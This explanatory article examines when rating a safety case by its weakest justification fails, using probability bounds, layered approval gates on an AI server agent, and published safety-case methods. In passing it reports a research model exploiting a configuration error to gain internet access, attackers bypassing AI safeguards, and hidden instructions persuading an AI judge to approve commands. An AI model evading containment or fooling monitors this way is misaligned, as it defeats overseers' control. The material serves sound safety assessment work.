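# When taking the weakest of several safety justifications fails to bound risk

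## What it means to rely on the weakest of several safety justifications

A safety justification is an argument or test result offered as a reason to believe a system is safe. Decisions about hazardous systems usually rest on several of them. A manufacturer seeking approval for a new aircraft, for example, will have both flight tests and structural calculations, and the regulator has to form one judgement from them. A common method is to place as much confidence in the overall safety case as in its least trusted justification. This weakest-of-several rule is cautious in some cases but gives too much confidence in others, depending on how the justifications combine to support the conclusion.

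Engineers often set out their justifications in a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, date the idea to the 1970s. They describe the usual form as a tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims beneath it and evidence at the leaves. Each claim is either true or false, so an assessor can give a probability that it is true. That probability is the assessor's confidence in the claim, and doubt is one minus confidence. Someone who is 95% confident that a valve will close has 5% doubt.

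AI developers have begun to borrow the format. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

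### An action that must pass three gates

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's servers proposes to delete a directory of old backups to free disk space. The command must pass three gates, which are checks that approve or block a proposed action or release, and it runs only if all three approve. The first gate is a fixed rule set, a short program that compares the command with a list of forbidden patterns. The second is an AI judge, another language model that reads the command and the agent's stated reason and assesses whether the command is harmless. The third is a human reviewer, who looks at the same material and approves or rejects the command.

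A gate's miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that it wrongly approves. Say the company tries its gates on 1,000 commands that its engineers know to be unsafe, and the rule set approves 100 of them, the judge 50 and the reviewer 20. The miss rates are then 10%, 5% and 2%. The company mostly cares about the joint miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that every gate wrongly approves. The separate rates do not determine it. Gates are independent when mistakes by some of them on an unsafe command do not change the chance of mistakes by the others. If the gates were independent, the company could multiply the three rates and expect one unsafe command in 10,000 to get through. But perhaps the rule set and the judge also approved the 20 commands that the reviewer approved. The joint miss rate would then be 2%, which is 200 times as high. It cannot exceed 2% on these commands, because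 the reviewer stopped the other 980.

The word "minimum" causes some confusion here because taking the minimum can mean relying on either the best or the worst item in a list. The smallest miss rate belongs to the strongest gate, in this case the reviewer, while the smallest confidence belongs to the weakest argument.

A miss rate also differs from the doubt an assessor should have about an approved command, because that doubt depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe commands. Suppose the joint miss rate is 2% and the gates approve every safe command. If one proposal in 100 is unsafe, then 10,000 proposals include 100 unsafe ones, of which two get through alongside 9,900 safe ones, so the doubt about any approved command is about 0.02%. If 99 proposals in 100 are unsafe, the same gates let through 198 unsafe commands alongside 100 safe ones, so about two thirds of the approved commands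 are unsafe.

### Three practices that share a name

People who say they rely on the weakest justification may be doing different things. One practice is to set a threshold for the lowest score. The company could have every gate return a score between 0 and 1 and run the command only if the lowest score is at least 0.8. Scores of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.84 would pass. If the third score were 0.6 instead, the command would be blocked, however high the other two were.

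Another practice is the all-must-pass rule, under which the company approves a command only if every check approves it. With scores, this is equivalent to setting a threshold on the lowest one, since the lowest score reaches 0.8 exactly when all of them do. However, the scored version needs a common scale. If one check is a language model that scores nearly everything above 0.9, it will rarely block a command, and the company will have two working checks when it believes it has three.

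Requiring every approval blocks some safe work. If each of the three gates wrongly rejects 5% of safe commands, together they reject between 5% and 15%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. An extra gate can lower the joint miss rate and cannot raise it, as long as its presence does not make the existing gates more lenient. A reviewer who knows that two checks have already passed might read less carefully.

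A company can adopt the all-must-pass rule without holding any view about how often unsafe commands get through, but reporting the weakest confidence produces a probability, which can be wrong. A safety team that has 99%, 95% and 90% confidence in three arguments for deploying the agent might report 90% for the whole. It then needs a reason to think that the arguments combine in that way. The probability that an action is safe after passing every check depends on how often the agent proposes unsafe commands and on how the checks relate to one another. A team that applies the all-must-pass rule can easily overlook both and conclude that an action is at least 90% likely to be safe because it passed every check and the least reliable check is right nine times in ten.

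### Redundant safeguards and required premises

Suppose a house has a smoke alarm in the hall and another on the landing, and either is loud enough to wake everybody. The alarms are redundant safeguards because each can prevent the harm alone, so harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the hall alarm fails in 10% of fires and the landing alarm in 5%, the family sleeps through at most 5% of fires, because the landing alarm wakes them in the other 95% whether or not the hall alarm works. Under the weakest-of-several rule, the owner would claim only 90% protection, although the alarms provide at least 95%.

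Suppose a traveller will reach a wedding only if the train to the airport runs and the flight leaves. These are required premises, claims that must all be true for the conclusion to follow. The traveller is 90% confident about the train and 95% confident about the flight. The weakest-of-several rule again gives 90%, but this time the figure is too high unless the flight is cancelled only on days when the train isn't running either. The chance of arriving is 85.5% if the two failures are independent and 85% if they never happen on the same day.

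So the family has at least a 90% chance of waking up, while the traveller has at most a 90% chance of reaching the wedding. To tell which arrangement applies, it helps to imagine one part failing while the rest work. The family still wakes up if one alarm is dead, but a single cancelled flight makes the traveller miss the wedding.

The server example contains both kinds. The gates are redundant as protection against harm because a command runs only if all of them approve it, so any one can stop an unsafe command. The wording "The rule set approves, and the judge approves, and the reviewer approves" can mislead because it reads like a list of required premises. Within a single gate, the conditions usually are all required. The human reviewer is a working safeguard only if the screen shows the command that will really run and the reviewer understands it. High confidence in the reviewer's understanding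 doesn't help if the screen shows something else.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with the same structure, in which an engineer wants to use random tests as evidence that software is reliable. For the test process to be sound, the test oracle (the means of judging whether each outcome is correct) must be sound, the procedure must be sound, and the software tested must be the actual software. If the team tests the wrong version, the process is unsound even with a perfect oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby add a side condition that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process, and this too needs evidence.

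### Why the rule appeals to people

This approach is attractive largely because an assessor can apply it without knowing how the parts depend on each other. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each meant to be enough by itself and each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance is 10%. The assumption about dependence alone changes the answer by a factor of a billion. An assessor who takes the minimum of the failure rates reports 10% in both cases, which is never too optimistic as long as the 10% is correct.

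The rule also works on ratings in words, because picking the lower of "high" and "medium" doesn't require a numerical scale, as multiplying them would. The rule feels pessimistic, and for redundant safeguards it is, since a team that reports 90% while also holding arguments at 95% and 99% is reporting less confidence than the arguments together support. When the arguments are all required premises, the rule is not pessimistic, because it ignores the 5% and 1% of doubt about the other two.

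Bloomfield and Rushby write that confidence is a "weakest link" phenomenon, and conclude that a case is best when confidence in every claim is about equally high. They offer this as guidance on where developers should direct their attention while a case is incomplete. It is sensible for that purpose, but they do not calculate confidence in the whole case by taking the lowest value. They multiply confidences when the subclaims are independent and together guarantee the parent claim, and otherwise use other methods, such as adding up the doubts. By their reckoning, 15 to 25 claims that each rate "high" should yield only "medium" for the whole case, whereas taking the weakest claim's rating would give "high".

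### Layered safeguards in current AI practice

In AI safety, combining several protections is usually called defence in depth. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists it among the company's core principles, with aerospace and nuclear power as models, and describes redundant safeguards, layered so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". The company expects layering to make a failure less likely to get past the safeguards, but gives no rule for combining the layers' failure rates. Dung and Mai link the approach to the Swiss cheese model of accidents, in which each protection is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. They contrast it with an older hope of finding one extremely dependable technique, and prefer layering because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough where a failure would be catastrophic.

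The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management. It describes growing use of systems that combine safety-trained models with input and output filters and other monitors. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, covers five practices: filtering the training data, further training for safety, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. Not all of these are layers in the smoke-alarm sense. Evaluations inform the decision to release a model and the design of its other safeguards. If an evaluation wrongly finds a model harmless, the developer may make those safeguards too weak, so the evaluation's accuracy is closer to a required premise than to one more chance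 of stopping the harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends defence in depth across research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage, which is an all-must-pass rule for releases. The company tightened its safeguards after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Redundancy helped in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. One barrier had failed, but the company's monitors detected the access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

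The same account describes how OpenAI has tried to remove a required premise. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, but such a safeguard would ordinarily work only while the system was running. OpenAI has therefore arranged for output from its frontier research models to stop whenever Control Room becomes unavailable.

Layered systems still let attacks through. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. The miss rate per attempt could still be fairly low. If each attempt independently had a 6.7% chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once in ten attempts about half the time.

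## What the minimum bounds under any dependence, and what it does not

The limits given earlier for the two smoke alarms and the traveller's journey follow from the separate failure rates alone, whatever causes the failures. Both are Fréchet bounds, the tightest limits possible on the probability of a combination of events without knowing how the events depend on one another. According to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (2026), George Boole first stated such inequalities for the chance that at least one event happens, and Maurice Fréchet showed that they are the best possible.

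### Deriving the bounds

Suppose n safeguards have failure probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn, all for the same kind of occasion, such as an AI agent proposing an unsafe command. If the safeguards are redundant, harm requires all of them to fail. Every occasion on which they all fail is an occasion on which the first one fails, so the chance that all fail is at most p1. It is also an occasion on which the second one fails, so the chance is at most p2. The same holds for every safeguard in the list, which gives

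P(all fail) ≤ min(p1, …, pn).

The lower limit comes from looking at successes. The first safeguard works on a share 1 − p1 of occasions, the second on 1 − p2, and so on. The share on which at least one works cannot exceed the sum of these, which is n − (p1 + … + pn). All the safeguards fail on the remaining occasions, so

P(all fail) ≥ max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)).

This lower limit is zero for safeguards that usually work, so it matters only when failures are common. For example, two alarms that each fail in 70% of fires must both fail in at least 40% of them.

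For required premises, let p1 to pn be the doubts about the individual premises. The conclusion loses its support if at least one premise is false. That probability can't be smaller than the chance that any particular premise is false, so it is at least the largest of the doubts. It also can't be larger than their sum. Adding up the doubts counts every situation with one false premise once, and counts a situation with two false premises twice, so the sum may be too high but never too low. Hence

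max(p1, …, pn) ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ min(1, p1 + … + pn).

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state this result in terms of success, for chains of AI agents in which every agent has to do its part. The chance that they all succeed is at most the reliability of the worst agent. The guaranteed lower bound on that chance is often useless. With four agents that are each 75% reliable, the four 25% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the individual rates do not rule out a chain that never succeeds.

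### A worked example with three failure rates

If three safeguards have failure rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, they fail on 100, 150 and 200 of 1,000 unsafe cases respectively, but the rates don't determine which cases those are.

The failures could be nested, with the first safeguard failing on cases 1 to 100, the second on cases 1 to 150 and the third on cases 1 to 200. All three then fail on 100 cases, and at least one fails on 200. The failures could also be entirely separate, with the first safeguard failing on cases 1 to 100, the second on cases 101 to 250 and the third on cases 251 to 450. The three then never fail together, and at least one fails on 450 cases. These two arrangements reach the ends of both ranges, so nobody can tighten the bounds without further information.

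| How the failures relate | Redundant safeguards: chance that all three fail | Required premises: chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0.45 |
| They are independent | 0.003 | 0.388 |
| They are nested | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The figures for the independent case come from multiplying probabilities. The chance that all three redundant safeguards fail is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.003. The chance that all three required premises are true is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612, so the chance that at least one is false is 0.388.

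The weakest-of-several rule gives an overall doubt of 0.20 in both columns, which is the doubt about the least trusted part. For redundant safeguards, this is twice the highest possible doubt, so the rule is more cautious than necessary. For required premises, 0.20 is the lowest possible doubt, and it is correct only if the other two premises are never false while the least trusted one is true. If the premises are independent, the doubt is almost twice as high, and under other forms of dependence it could be as high as 0.45.

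*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) compares formulas for safety cases using the same three numbers, written as confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, depending on how the subclaims support the parent claim.

### Correlation and the minimum

The arrangement that is worst for redundant safeguards is the best for required premises. With two parts, a single number accounts for this. Let c be the amount by which the chance that both fail exceeds the product of their failure rates (statisticians call it the covariance). Then

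P(both fail) = p1p2 + c

P(at least one fails) = p1 + p2 − p1p2 − c.

If failures tend to occur together, c is positive. A positive c raises the chance that both fail and lowers the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that multiplying reliabilities is cautious for a chain whose parts are positively correlated, but overstates the combined reliability of redundant parts.

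*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If they were independent, at least one would fail 9.75% of the time and both would fail 0.25% of the time. With the correlation measured in the paper, at least one fails about 8.33% of the time, which is 15% less often, and both fail about 1.67% of the time, which is 6.7 times as often. The correlation therefore helps when both steps must work, but it makes the second step a much less reliable backup for the first than it would be under independence.

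However, c has an upper limit. If p1 is the smaller failure rate, the two safeguards can't fail together more often than p1, so c is at most p1(1 − p2). At that limit, the other safeguard fails whenever the better one does. The two steps above would then fail together 5% of the time, which is 20 times the independent figure but no more than either step's own rate. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, describes the same limit for gates on an AI agent's actions. The joint miss rate equals the lowest single miss rate when every case that gets past the most accurate gate also gets past all the others.

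Correlation alone can make the product of the failure rates far lower than the true joint failure rate, but it can never make the minimum too low. In the worked example, the true joint rate might be 0.10, about 33 times the product of 0.003. The possible error grows as the safeguards improve. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 occasions, the product is one in a million, but they might fail together once in 1,000.

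The minimum takes only the best safeguard into account. A company that adds a second safeguard with the same failure rate as the first can't claim a lower joint failure rate on this basis, although the second safeguard may well have helped. To claim a lower rate, it needs evidence about how the failures overlap. The logician Theodore Hailperin observed that linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, can find the best possible bounds when some of the overlaps are known. The title *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* indicates that the general problem is computationally hard, so no fast method is known for every case.

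### Adding a gate

The minimum bound compares several gates at one time, but a company may also want to know the effect of adding another. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that under an all-must-pass rule, an extra gate cannot raise the rate of wrongful approvals, even if it is an AI judge of unknown quality.

The proof starts with a list of defective cases, fixed before any gate examines them. Let A be the set of listed cases that the existing gates approve. Once the company adds the new gate, a defective case gets through only if it is in A and the new gate also approves it. The cases that now get through are therefore all in A. Since the length of the list hasn't changed, the share that gets through cannot rise.

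The proof holds however bad the new gate is. If the gate approves everything, the joint miss rate does not change. If an attacker hides instructions in the text that persuade an AI judge to approve a command, a rule set that would have blocked the command still blocks it, so the attacker gains nothing over a system without the judge. A bad judge can still reject good work, and the theorem allows the rate of these rejections to rise.

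The result reverses if approval by any one gate is enough. A defective case then gets through if it belongs to A or if the new gate approves it, so the set of wrongful approvals contains A and cannot shrink. The gates are then required premises, because a single wrong approval is enough to cause harm. For gates with miss rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the joint miss rate is between 0.20 and 0.45, whereas requiring every gate's approval would keep it at or below 0.10. The software that accompanies *Bounded Loops* combines gates only by requiring every approval, and raises an error if a user asks for any other rule.

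The theorem also assumes that the existing gates and the inputs stay the same. Suppose a company has a rule set that misses 10% of unsafe commands. It adds a judge that misses 15%, and because the judge is there, it relaxes some rules that were blocking useful work. If the rule set now misses 30%, the two gates together could miss as many as 15%, so the company may be less safe with two gates than it was with one. Any increase would come from relaxing the rules, which would let 30% through without the judge.

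Some systems instead use a vote, such as running a command if at least two of three gates approve it. Suppose the miss rates are again 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. On 1,000 unsafe commands, the gates make 450 wrong approvals in total. Each unsafe command needs at least two approvals to run, so at most 225 can run. The gates reach this limit if the first and second both approve 25 of the commands, the first and third another 75, and the second and third another 125, with no command approved by all three. The joint miss rate is then 0.225, higher than that of any single gate. If the gates were independent, it would be 0.059.

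Nested failures would give a miss rate of 0.15, which is below the worst case here because some of the least accurate gate's misses would fall on commands that the other two block. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, proves the sharp limit for any "at least k of n" rule and shows how to construct a distribution that reaches it. When one gate is far worse than the rest, half the sum of the miss rates is higher than this limit. With miss rates of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, half the sum is 0.50, but an unsafe command can get two approvals only if at least one of the two better gates approves it, so the true limit is 0.10.

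### Four conditions for the bound

If a system's safeguards fail together more often than the lowest rate in its safety documents, correlation between them can't be the whole explanation. The minimum bounds the risk from redundant safeguards when four conditions hold:

1. Each safeguard is enough to prevent the harm alone.
2. The failure rates are the true rates, not merely estimates of them.
3. The rates hold for the inputs that will arrive in use.
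4. The rates refer to the same unit of exposure as the risk in question.

These conditions have to hold only for the safeguard whose rate the team reports. The proof shows that the joint failure rate is no higher than p1, whatever the other rates are, so a mistake about p2 doesn't affect a claim based on p1, but the claim depends entirely on the estimate of p1.

#### Each safeguard is enough alone

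In the earlier example, the company's AI judge misses 5% of unsafe commands and its human reviewer misses 2%. Suppose the company has no rule set and, to save time, shows the reviewer only the commands that the judge finds suspicious, while the rest run immediately. Out of 1,000 unsafe commands, the judge misses 50, and these run without review. Even a perfect reviewer could not get the joint miss rate below 5%. The 2% figure may still be accurate for the commands that reach the reviewer, but the reviewer can no longer prevent the harm without the judge.

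A safeguard may also detect a problem without being able to stop it. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, requires the evaluator to test human review by inserting known errors, at a realistic workload, and measuring how many the reviewer catches. A person's presence alone does not count as a control. If the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action, *R-BED* treats the claim that human review protects the system as refuted.

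#### The rates are true

Tests only estimate a failure rate, so a gate that makes no mistakes in n independent trials could still have a true miss rate above zero. Srivastava gives the upper limit on that rate at confidence level c as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, it takes 29 clean trials to show that the miss rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

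Choosing the lowest of several estimates makes the problem worse, because the lowest is more likely to be low by chance. Suppose three gates each have a true miss rate of 10%, and the company tests each on its own sample of 20 unsafe commands. Each gate has about a 12% chance of catching all 20, and there is about a 32% chance that at least one does. The company would then observe a lowest miss rate of zero and might report it as a bound on the joint miss rate, even though the joint rate could be 10%.

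A company can correct for this by demanding more confidence in each estimate. To be 95% confident that all three upper limits are correct, it can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. This works because the argument requires all three limits as premises, and the chance that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances of being wrong. Each gate then needs 39 clean trials instead of 29 to support a limit of 10%.

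More trials don't help if the test counts its results wrongly. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured gates for a catalogue of 69 tasks by making defective copies of work that the gates had accepted, along with some harmless variations. In an early run, 84 of 233 altered copies produced the verdict that the gate could not run, because the checkers misclassified empty or malformed files as faults in the checker. The analysis left these difficult cases out of the total, which is partly why the rate of wrongful approvals looked perfect. If several gates share a faulty test set or scoring procedure, all their rates can be too low, and taking the minimum offers no protection.

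#### The rates hold for the inputs that arrive

After the team repaired its gates, the gates wrongly approved none of 209 defective copies, which put the miss rate at or below 1.8% with 95% confidence. But the team had used the same kinds of defect to find the faults it repaired. The same gates wrongly approved 23.3% of copies with a new family of defects. The earlier result was accurate for the old defects, but it did not bound the miss rate for new ones.

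One gate in the catalogue was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to a list of known law reports and checked each one it found. If an invented case was cited to a report that wasn't on the list, the search missed it and the document passed. The gate could have a very low miss rate on invented citations to listed reports and still miss every invented citation to an unlisted one.

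Yang found a similar difference without any attacker adapting to the gates. The study tested 174 fixed rules on 560 actions that should have been blocked, and the rules missed 13.4% overall. They missed 6.2% in the benchmark their developers had used to tune them, and 6.1% in a second collection, whose failures had prompted the developers to add rules. In a third collection, which covered areas the default rules did not target, such as cloud identity and databases, they missed 46 of 87 actions, or 52.9%. A company that used the 6.2% from the tuning benchmark as a bound for cloud work would have been wrong by a factor of more than eight. An attacker who looks for inputs that pass every check could raise the miss rate further.

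Even so, the theorem about adding a gate holds when the inputs change, as long as performance with and without the gate is compared on the same new inputs. Adding the rule set to a judge can't increase wrongful approvals on cloud commands, but it may reduce them by much less than the old tests suggested.

#### The units match

A joint miss rate for one unsafe command does not bound the chance of an accident in a year. Srivastava calculates that a 1% chance of failure on each of 100 independent occasions gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, and repeated attempts by an attacker raise the risk in the same way. The company therefore has to state whether its figure is per command, per session or per year before comparing it with the risk it will accept.

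Rates based on time can also mislead. Suppose a monitor is offline for 1% of the hours in a year and otherwise works perfectly. It could still miss far more than 1% of unsafe commands, because the server faults that take it offline may also prompt the AI agent to attempt drastic repairs. If half the year's unsafe commands arrive during those hours, the monitor misses that half. The minimum bound holds however the safeguards are correlated, but a rate per hour can be useless as a rate per command when a safeguard's outages tend to coincide with unsafe commands.

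A bound on how often harm occurs also provides little information about how much harm there will be. In an invented example from Srivastava, an independent limit check on an AI agent reduces the chance that a failure leads to harm from 80% to 1%. The average severity of the remaining harms rises from 60 to 70 units because the check stops the smaller ones but not the larger ones. The check is still well worth having, since it reduces the expected loss per session from 1.92 units to 0.028. But a company that assumed the average severity would stay at 60 units would have expected a loss of only 0.024.

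## Arguments that need every premise to hold

The conclusion of a safety case usually depends on every claim supporting it, so the reasoning fails if any one of them is false. The argument can therefore justify no more confidence in its conclusion than the assessor has in the weakest claim. It may justify far less, and the gap tends to widen as the case grows.

### How confidence travels up a safety case

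Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method of building and assessing safety cases in small, explicit steps. Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that are unused in normal operation but that a fault might activate. They test the program and record how much of its code the tests exercised. This record supports a measured claim, that the tests achieved a certain coverage. The assessor then estimates how probable this makes the useful claim, that the program has no unreachable code. The step also relies on a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the reasoning to be sound. Here, the engineers must have measured coverage on the code the machine runs, not the source code.

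In one worked example, the assessor is 80% confident in a subclaim and 90% confident in the side-claim, and takes off a further 5% for the inference from test coverage to unreachable code. After this single step, confidence in the conclusion is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 68.4%, although the lowest of the three figures was 80%. The conclusion then becomes a premise for a higher claim, and the assessor repeats the calculation up to the top of the case.

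Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed two formulas for confidence in a claim that rests on several subclaims. In the first, which is for independent subclaims, the assessor multiplies the confidences in the subclaims. In the second, the assessor adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, or reports zero if the total exceeds 100%. The second formula gives the Fréchet lower limit, so it holds however the subclaims depend on each other.

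### Taking an AI system offline within a week

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both formulas to part of a safety case about the misuse of an AI system for cyberattacks. The case tries to show that the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Developers cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has yet imagined, so the case relies partly on monitoring after release. It claims that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

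- **Detection:** monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- **Revision:** the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting a novel attack.
- **Removal:** the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

The confidences are 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal. Barrett and colleagues chose the inputs for illustration and did not measure them. For removal, they started with 80% confidence because a drill had succeeded, then lowered it because the drill might not have represented real conditions, where staff under pressure might not follow the emergency protocol.

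The weakest-of-several rule gives 48%, about an even chance of meeting the deadline. The product is 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218, or roughly one chance in five. The doubts are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the guaranteed lower bound is zero. (The product that Barrett and colleagues report is 20%, because they also multiply by their confidence in a side-claim that the three stages follow one another without delay.)

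If the three figures were separate estimates and nobody knew how the subclaims were related, any value from 0 to 48% would be possible. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact in this case. Their reason is the chain rule of probability, which holds whether or not the events are independent:

P(all three) = P(detection) × P(revision | detection) × P(removal | detection and revision).

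The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying confidences is usually an approximation because assessors estimate each one without assuming that the other claims are true. But the definitions of these subclaims already include those conditions. The five days for revision start when the developer detects an attack, and the one day for removal starts when the safety claim becomes false. The 81% is therefore the confidence that revision will be on time once detection has happened. Out of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, detection is on time in 480, both detection and revision are on time in 389, and all three steps are on time in 218.

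Multiplying the estimates only works if the assessors estimated each stage's chance of success assuming the earlier stages had succeeded. Barrett and colleagues point out that the three stages may share a budget, a team and research insights. Suppose an assessor based the 56% for removal on developers in general. A developer that has already met two deadlines is probably well staffed, and might have a 70% chance of meeting the next one. The product would then be 27%, which is higher than 21.8% but still well below 48%.

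The claim about seven days is also slightly weaker than the three subclaims together. If detection takes two days and revision takes three, the detection subclaim is false, but the developer can still remove the system within the week. So 21.8% is the exact confidence that all three stages will meet their own deadlines, but the chance of removal within seven days could be higher. It could even exceed the 48% ceiling, which limits what this argument can justify. A developer who wants to claim more needs a further argument, for example that quick revisions will often make up for late detection.

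The weakest-of-several rule can also misdirect effort. If the developer improved its removal procedure until confidence in it reached 90%, the product of the confidences would rise from 21.8% to 35%. The lowest confidence would stay at 48%, so a manager who watched only that number would conclude that the work had achieved nothing.

The sum of the doubts equals the chance that at least one claim is false when no two claims can be false together, and overstates it otherwise. The lower bound on the chance that every claim holds therefore doesn't require the claims to be independent. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact if the claims are independent, and that the bound therefore assumes independence. The mistake doesn't change their numbers, but a team that believed it might discard the bound when its claims were correlated, which is also when it could no longer rely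 on the product.

Barrett and colleagues also calculate how strong the parts would have to be to justify 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The seven inputs are the evidence for each subclaim, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delays. If all seven have the same value, both formulas require about 99.3%. Seven independent inputs at 95% give only 69.8%, and the guaranteed minimum without assuming independence is 65%, although 95% for each would be enough under the weakest-of-several rule. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to achieve for claims about uncertain future events, and this argument is only a fragment of a full safety case.

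### Twenty premises at 95%

Suppose now that an assessor is 95% confident in every premise of an argument, and the argument needs them all.

| Number of premises | Weakest premise | Product, if independent | Guaranteed lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90.3% | 90% |
| 5 | 95% | 77.4% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 59.9% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 35.8% | 0% |

If an argument needs 20 independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true, at least one is more likely than not to be false. The weakest-of-several rule still gives the argument 95%, which is correct only if all 20 premises are false in the same 5% of scenarios, perhaps because they all depend on one assumption. If no two premises are ever false together, the twenty 5% chances add up to 100%, so the argument never holds. An assessor who doesn't know how the premises are related would need 99.75% confidence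 in each to be sure of at least 95% for the conclusion.

Rating confidence in words hides how far it falls when an argument needs every premise to hold. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) describes a scale by Denney, Pai and Habli with five equal bands, from "very low" for 0–20% to "very high" for 80–100%. On this scale, two independent premises at 75% are both "high", but their product is 56%, which is "medium". Twenty premises at 95% are all "very high", but their product is "low". An assessor who took the lowest rating would report "high" for the pair and "very high" for the twenty.

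Verbal ratings such as "high" also omit information needed to calculate the probability that every premise holds. If two independent premises each have a 79% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 62%, which is still "high". If each has a 62% chance, the chance that both hold is 38%, which is "low". An assessor who sees only that both premises are "high" cannot tell these cases apart. Taking the lowest rating avoids this problem only by assuming that the doubts about the premises overlap completely.

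### A test of twelve methods

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, most of which treat a lack of evidence for a claim differently from evidence against it. The last uses weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the published example, then altered it to see whether the result remained plausible. They reused the original weights and rules where they could, so that a method's supporters could not easily blame implausible results on the choice of settings.

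They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was too unclear to build on.

One counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, in which an assessor scores each piece of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, with the three scores adding up to 1. The example argument concludes that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all the identified hazards of a system. Graydon and Holloway extended the original example to 21 hazards. A formal proof supports the claim that engineers have eliminated each of the first 20, and a combination of testing and fault analysis supports the claim about the last. Each proof scores 0.80 for sufficiency, and the evidence about the last hazard scores 0.815. The method averages these scores, so the conclusion scores 0.801.

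Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it was meant to show. Its sufficiency falls to 0.05 and its insufficiency rises to 0.90. The new average is

(19 × 0.80 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765.

The conclusion has lost less than four points, although the claim about one of the hazards now has almost no support. Ayoub and colleagues rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. The uncertainty here is only 0.096, so this argument would still pass.

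The conclusion is about all the hazards, so it can't have more support than the claim about hazard 20. An average can exceed this limit. The weakest-of-several rule would have given 0.05, and an assessor would have noticed the faulty proof at once. The rule is better than averaging when an argument needs all its premises and one of them is very weak, but it does badly when many premises are each somewhat doubtful.

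Graydon and Holloway also merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and reported that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure seems to be an arithmetic mistake, because it comes from dividing by 21, the original number of hazards, when only three remain after the merger. Dividing by three gives 0.555. This still supports their complaint that the result depends on how engineers divide up the hazards, though the drop is much smaller.

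None of the twelve methods took the minimum, so the study did not test the weakest-of-several rule. Its counterexamples are evidence about that rule only when reworked with the minimum, as above. Graydon and Holloway mention the minimum only when discussing a method by Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara, who defend their formula by listing its desirable properties. Graydon and Holloway reply that taking the weaker of two assessments, or their mean, would have the same properties, so the properties can't show that a formula gives trustworthy results.

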